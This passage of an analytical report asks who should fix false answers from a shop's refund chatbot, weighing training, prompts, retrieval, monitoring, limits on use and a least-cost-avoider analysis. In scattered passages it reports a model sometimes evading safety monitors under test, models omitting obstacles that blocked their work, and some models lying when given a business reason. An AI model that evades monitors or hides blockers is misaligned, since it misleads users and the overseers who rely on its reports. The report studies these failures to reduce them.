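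Neither comparison isolates a training method, because the models differ in many ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of the model's answers, without saying how much each contributed. It reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is evidence that training can change a model's behaviour, but the flags covered misbehaviour in general, not false answers specifically.

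A big advantage of fixing false answers in training is that the fix can reach many models and deployers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained these two cheaper models with methods similar to Astra's, and that the advances in factuality carried over. A shop whose chatbot runs on Luna would benefit without changing anything.

The developer pays for the training, but users also lose out when the model declines a question it would have answered correctly. Training is also a poor way to teach a model facts that change. If the developer taught it the 60-day rule and Tarn cut the limit to 45 days in January, the model would still have the old rule in its weights, whereas Tarn could correct a web page the same afternoon.

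An instruction can easily undo the benefit of a fix to the model, as it did when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess. The developer can also lose that benefit by accident when it trains the next model, so it has to test for the fault again.

### Changing the instructions, documents and checks

A contractor can rewrite a prompt in minutes, and Aesthetify's instruction and filter show that a small change can stop a particular false statement. But Germani and Spitale point out that a prompt can only make a correct answer more likely. It cannot make up for gaps in the training data or rule out hallucination. Telling a model to act as a cardiologist may change how it answers a medical question without making it more reliable, and a bot that Tarn calls a returns expert may be no more accurate about returns than before.

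Germani and Spitale argue that when users don't know enough to judge an answer, more of the burden falls on limits to retrieval, visible sources and ways of verifying claims. Tarn's customer lacked that knowledge. The evidence is also better for supplying documents than for rewording prompts. Google's overviews were wrong much less often than Gemini 3 Pro answering from memory, although the two tests were not closely matched.

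Checking each answer against its source need not cost much. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, where a token is a short chunk of text. If a check read 3,000 tokens, including the bot's answer and the returns page, and wrote 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict, it would cost 1.1 cents, or $110 for 10,000 answers. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost four times as much. If 1% of those answers each misled a customer into losing £150, preventing just one of those losses would cover the cost of checking all 10,000 answers with Sol.

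The check would also slow down every reply, miss copied errors and block some correct answers, for example when the page left out a detail the bot got right. It would protect only Tarn's customers, unless the contractor used the same software for other shops.

Some of these fixes are more likely than others to keep working when the model changes. A prompt works only if the model follows it, and a new model may interpret the same words differently. If the software shows a link to the returns section whenever the search finds nothing, the fix works with any model because no model writes the reply. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, and had replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol and then GPT-6.2 Sol by 17 November. A contractor that relied on a prompt would have had to repeat its tests for each new version.

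### Limits on use, testing and redress

Blaming the deployer leads to different remedies. Tarn can limit the bot to certain subjects, test it before launch, monitor its replies and compensate the people the bot misled. The evidence for these measures comes mostly from individual cases and arithmetic rather than controlled comparisons of deployers.

A limit on use is the most certain of these fixes. If Tarn sends every question about refunds to a fixed page, the model can't invent a refund rule. This works whichever model the shop rents. But customers with unusual questions need to ask staff, and the shop loses part of what it paid for.

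A test by the contractor in April, before launch, would have missed the July fault because the page moved in May. Monitoring could have found it. Suppose 5% of the bot's conversations are about returning sale items and the bot answers 40% of those falsely, so 2% of all its replies are false for this reason. An employee who compared 100 random replies a week with Tarn's policies would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one of these false replies in the first week. Tarn instead learned of the problem from a complaint in September.

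Automatic monitoring can cover every reply, but it costs more and may become less effective as models improve. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. It still regards aligning the model as the main way to prevent misbehaviour, with monitoring as an extra layer. One reason for caution is that the monitors read the model's written reasoning, which Astra can control better than GPT-5.6 Sol can. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Refund answers are easier to monitor, because the monitor can compare the reply with the policy and ignore the reasoning.

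Monitoring also helps Tarn find the customers it owes money. If 1,200 people asked about sale items between May and September and the bot misled 40% of them, about 480 people received a false answer. Most would never complain, because they still believe it. With complete records, Tarn could write to all of them and reopen the returns period. The cost would give Tarn a strong reason to make the bot more accurate, though these steps would not do so themselves.

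### What a model owes the truth under instructions

These remedies assume that Tarn wants its bot to give accurate answers. A developer also has to decide what its model should do when a deployer's instructions favour a false answer.

OpenAI's Model Spec lets a deployer's explicit instruction override the default of honesty, but its other rules still apply, including one against illegal conduct. So that permission alone would not cover a lie that cheated customers out of refunds they were legally owed.

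Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how the company wants its Claude models to behave, is stricter. It treats honesty as close to an absolute rule. A deployer, which Anthropic calls an operator, may give Claude another name, restrict it to certain subjects or tell it to keep information confidential, but may not use it to deceive users against their interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

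OpenAI's approach allows uses in which a falsehood is harmless or expected, such as a game or a training exercise for sales staff. Anthropic also allows many of these, because its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions and not to role-play or persuasive writing that a user has requested.

The difference would matter if Tarn told its bot to deny refunds that both the shop and the model knew were owed. It would matter much less if the system prompt contained the false sentence "Sale items cannot be returned". With no other information about the policy, an honest model would repeat the sentence and mislead the customer. A rule about honesty can stop a model from saying what it has reason to think is false, but here the model would have no reason to doubt the sentence.

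The two companies' rules therefore suggest that the developer is responsible for how the model treats statements that conflict with its other information, and the deployer for whether the information it supplies is true. The hardest cases fall between these two responsibilities. For example, the prompt might exclude sale items from returns while the returns page allows them. Tarn may be trying to cheat its customers, or it may have changed the policy that morning and not yet updated the page. If the model always followed the page, it might disregard a correct instruction. It would be safer for the bot to tell the customer that its information conflicts and pass her question to staff, and for the software to alert the shop.

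Published rules are only a rough guide to what a model does. In KnownLieBench, GPT-5.5 never lied when instructed to, even though OpenAI's default allows overrides. Some other models lied when given only a business reason to. Before choosing a model, a contractor should test it with the prompt it will use in deployment, including any reasons the prompt gives for preferring one answer.

### How Codex made up for a fault in GPT-6.2

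OpenAI recently reduced a fault in its models by adding instructions to one product. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

An omission can amount to a false answer. Suppose the agency asks a coding agent to copy Tarn's policy pages into the bot's document store. The returns page is missing, so the agent copies the others and reports that the store is up to date. The agency would reasonably conclude that every page was there, and the bot could start inventing return rules again.

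A buyer who looked only at hallucination rates could miss answers that omit an obstacle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations and deceptive interactions with users in separate chapters. The hallucination chapter covers cases that users flagged, while the deception chapter includes coding tasks and a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls its test for omitted obstacles "Blocker Deception". Users are also unlikely to flag an omission, because they often do not know about the obstacle.

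The success of the Codex instructions suggests that the models could recognise and report the obstacles, but too often did not do so by default. The instructions changed the models' behaviour in Codex but not their weights. According to Rojas, OpenAI released the models at the same time in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through its API, the service that lets other companies build on them. A contractor that uses the API writes its own instructions, which may not correct the fault.

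OpenAI reported both the problem and the partial remedy, but the remedy could hide the problem from later testers. If they ran the next model only inside Codex, a good result might come from the instructions, and OpenAI might wrongly conclude that training had solved the problem. They could avoid this by testing the old and new models with and without the instructions. If the new model did worse without them, and the instructions improved both models equally, it would still be worse than the old one in the product, even if it looked acceptable there.

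The company had recently withheld a model over a different problem. Rojas reports that it scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. Withholding a model protects users of every product, but they also lose its improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the GPT-6.2 models otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which may explain why OpenAI considered instructions enough. He is less reassured because he expects the challenges to grow and the tests to become more misleading, so he takes equal scores to mean that alignment is falling behind.

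The instructions are a sensible temporary measure because they reached Codex users at launch, and retraining would have taken longer. However, they fix Codex but not the model. OpenAI could help API customers by giving them the exact wording, and could make the fix last by training the next model to report obstacles without being told. Otherwise every contractor has to discover the fault, write its own fix and test it again when the model changes. The last change came after about eleven weeks, when GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra.

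### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

When several parties could reduce the same kind of false answer, we need a way to choose between them. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed one in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should be just and, within that limit, should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. The law can do this by making the party that can avoid the accidents most cheaply, the least-cost avoider, pay for them. That party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than the losses it prevents.

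Suppose 1,000 shops rent the same model. Each shop's bot answers 10,000 questions a year and misleads 1% of the customers who ask them, at a loss of £150 per misled customer. Without precautions, the losses total £15 million a year. The table compares four responses, using invented figures.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £15 million | £15 million |
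| Every customer spends two minutes checking each answer | £4 million | £0 | £4 million |
| The developer trains the model to decline more often, which prevents a quarter of the losses | £0.2 million | £11.25 million | £11.45 million |
| Each shop pays £300 for an alert when the search fails, which prevents 90% of the losses | £0.3 million | £1.5 million | £1.8 million |
| The developer and the shops both act | £0.5 million | £1.125 million | £1.625 million |

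The cost to customers assumes that their time is worth £12 an hour. Customers cannot tell which answers are false, so they would have to spend two minutes checking each one, including the true ones. Air Canada in effect expected its passenger to make such a check. Even perfect checking would cost more than twice as much as the shops' alert and the remaining losses combined.

The developer's precaution costs least, but the shops' alert gives a much lower total, so Calabresi's principle favours making the shops responsible. However, the total is lowest when both act, assuming that the alert still prevents 90% of the losses that remain after retraining. If the shops had to bear all the losses, the developer might have no reason to spend £200,000 on retraining, even though this would save the shops £375,000. The shops could in theory pay for the retraining, but a thousand small businesses would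 find this hard to organise, and each would prefer the others to pay.

When it is unclear who can avoid a loss most cheaply, Calabresi suggested placing it on the party best able to bargain for someone else to prevent it. That supports making Tarn pay its customer, since the shop has a contract with its contractor and the customer has a contract only with the shop. The argument is weaker further up the chain, where standard terms that a small shop cannot change cap what the developer owes.

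### Control and knowledge as rival tests

The court in Hamm relied mainly on control, which is easier to establish than the cost of precautions that nobody has taken. A judge can see that a clinic switched off its chatbot, but may have no reliable estimate of what a better model would have cost. Relying on control can also prevent the unfairness of demanding a precaution from someone who cannot take it.

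Control does not always single out one party, though. Tarn can change the prompt, the agency can change the search and the developer can change the weights, and each of these affects the answer. Control also does not show whose effort would be worthwhile. The developer could in principle train a version of its model on Tarn's returns policy, but this would cost far more than correcting one web page.

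Knowledge of a fault is a better guide to blame, as the contrast between the old contractor and the web designer showed, but it works less well as a rule for repair. Those who know of a fault may be unable to fix it, as the contractor was once it lost access to the bot after August. And if only those who knew of a fault had to act, companies would have a reason not to test their products.

In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the principle, combining the three tests. They asked which party is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party needs both knowledge and control. For questions about returns, Tarn has most of the knowledge, because it knows its policy and what a mistake costs, but the developer knows more about how often its model guesses when documents are missing.

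Knowledge is also much easier to transfer than control. The old contractor could have told Tarn about the invented rules in a short email, and the developer can publish its test results for all its customers at once. Passing on what one knows is therefore often the easiest precaution, and the case for making it a duty doesn't depend on who finally pays.

The principle still cannot replace a judgement about fairness, as Calabresi accepted. The new agency may be able to reconnect the returns page most cheaply, but it would be unfair to make it pay for an answer the bot gave before Tarn hired the agency.

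### Retraining a model when a page is missing

Fixing the wrong layer first can mislead many more people. If 10,000 customers asked about sale items over the next year, then at the rates in the agency's tests, the shop would mislead about 3,000 of them if it replaced the model and about 1,000 if it restored the page. Wrongly blaming the model would therefore leave about 2,000 more customers misled, even though the new model was better than the old one.

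If the shop upgraded from GPT-6.2 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra, it would also pay four times as much per token. Having a model retrained would probably take longer than restoring a page, and customers would keep getting the old answers in the meantime.

The opposite mistake is to treat a weakness in the model as a missing page. The agency could restore the returns page, see far fewer false answers and close the case. If someone moved the delivery page the following month, the model might invent a delivery charge. Other shops that used the model would have the same problem, and the developer would not hear about it from Tarn.

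Blaming Tarn alone can also go wrong. The shop might just put a stronger warning beside the chat window and leave the search, the prompt and the model unchanged. If it changed everything at once, false answers might fall sharply, but nobody would know which changes had helped. The shop could then keep an expensive model for years, crediting it with an improvement that came from a free web page.

The table gives a starting point for each kind of false answer. An invented answer appears twice because a shop can supply its own policy but cannot supply documents for every question people ask a general assistant. The last column matters most when the party that notices a fault cannot repair it.

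| Kind of false answer | First place to fix | Second safeguard | Who must tell whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, about the deployer's own policy | The search and the missing document | A fixed reply with a link when the search finds nothing | The web team tells the contractor when pages move, and the contractor tells the deployer when the bot makes up rules |
| Invented, about general knowledge | The model's training and grading | Retrieval from reliable sources | The developer tells deployers how often the model guesses, on which kinds of question |
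| Misread from a correct document | The model, by retraining or replacing it | A check of each answer against the document | The contractor sends the developer the question, the document and the answer |
| Copied from a false or outdated document | The document | Expiry dates and regular reviews of the document store | Whoever changes a policy tells whoever runs the document store |
| Instructed | The system prompt | A model that does not state what its documents contradict | The contractor shows the deployer the full prompt, and the developer explains which instructions the model will follow |
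| Agreed with a user's mistake | The reward signals in training | Neutral suggested questions and a check of each answer | The developer tells deployers how the model responds to confident false claims |
| Left out an obstacle | The model's training | An instruction to report obstacles, and an automatic log of failed steps | The developer gives API customers the test results and the wording that helped |
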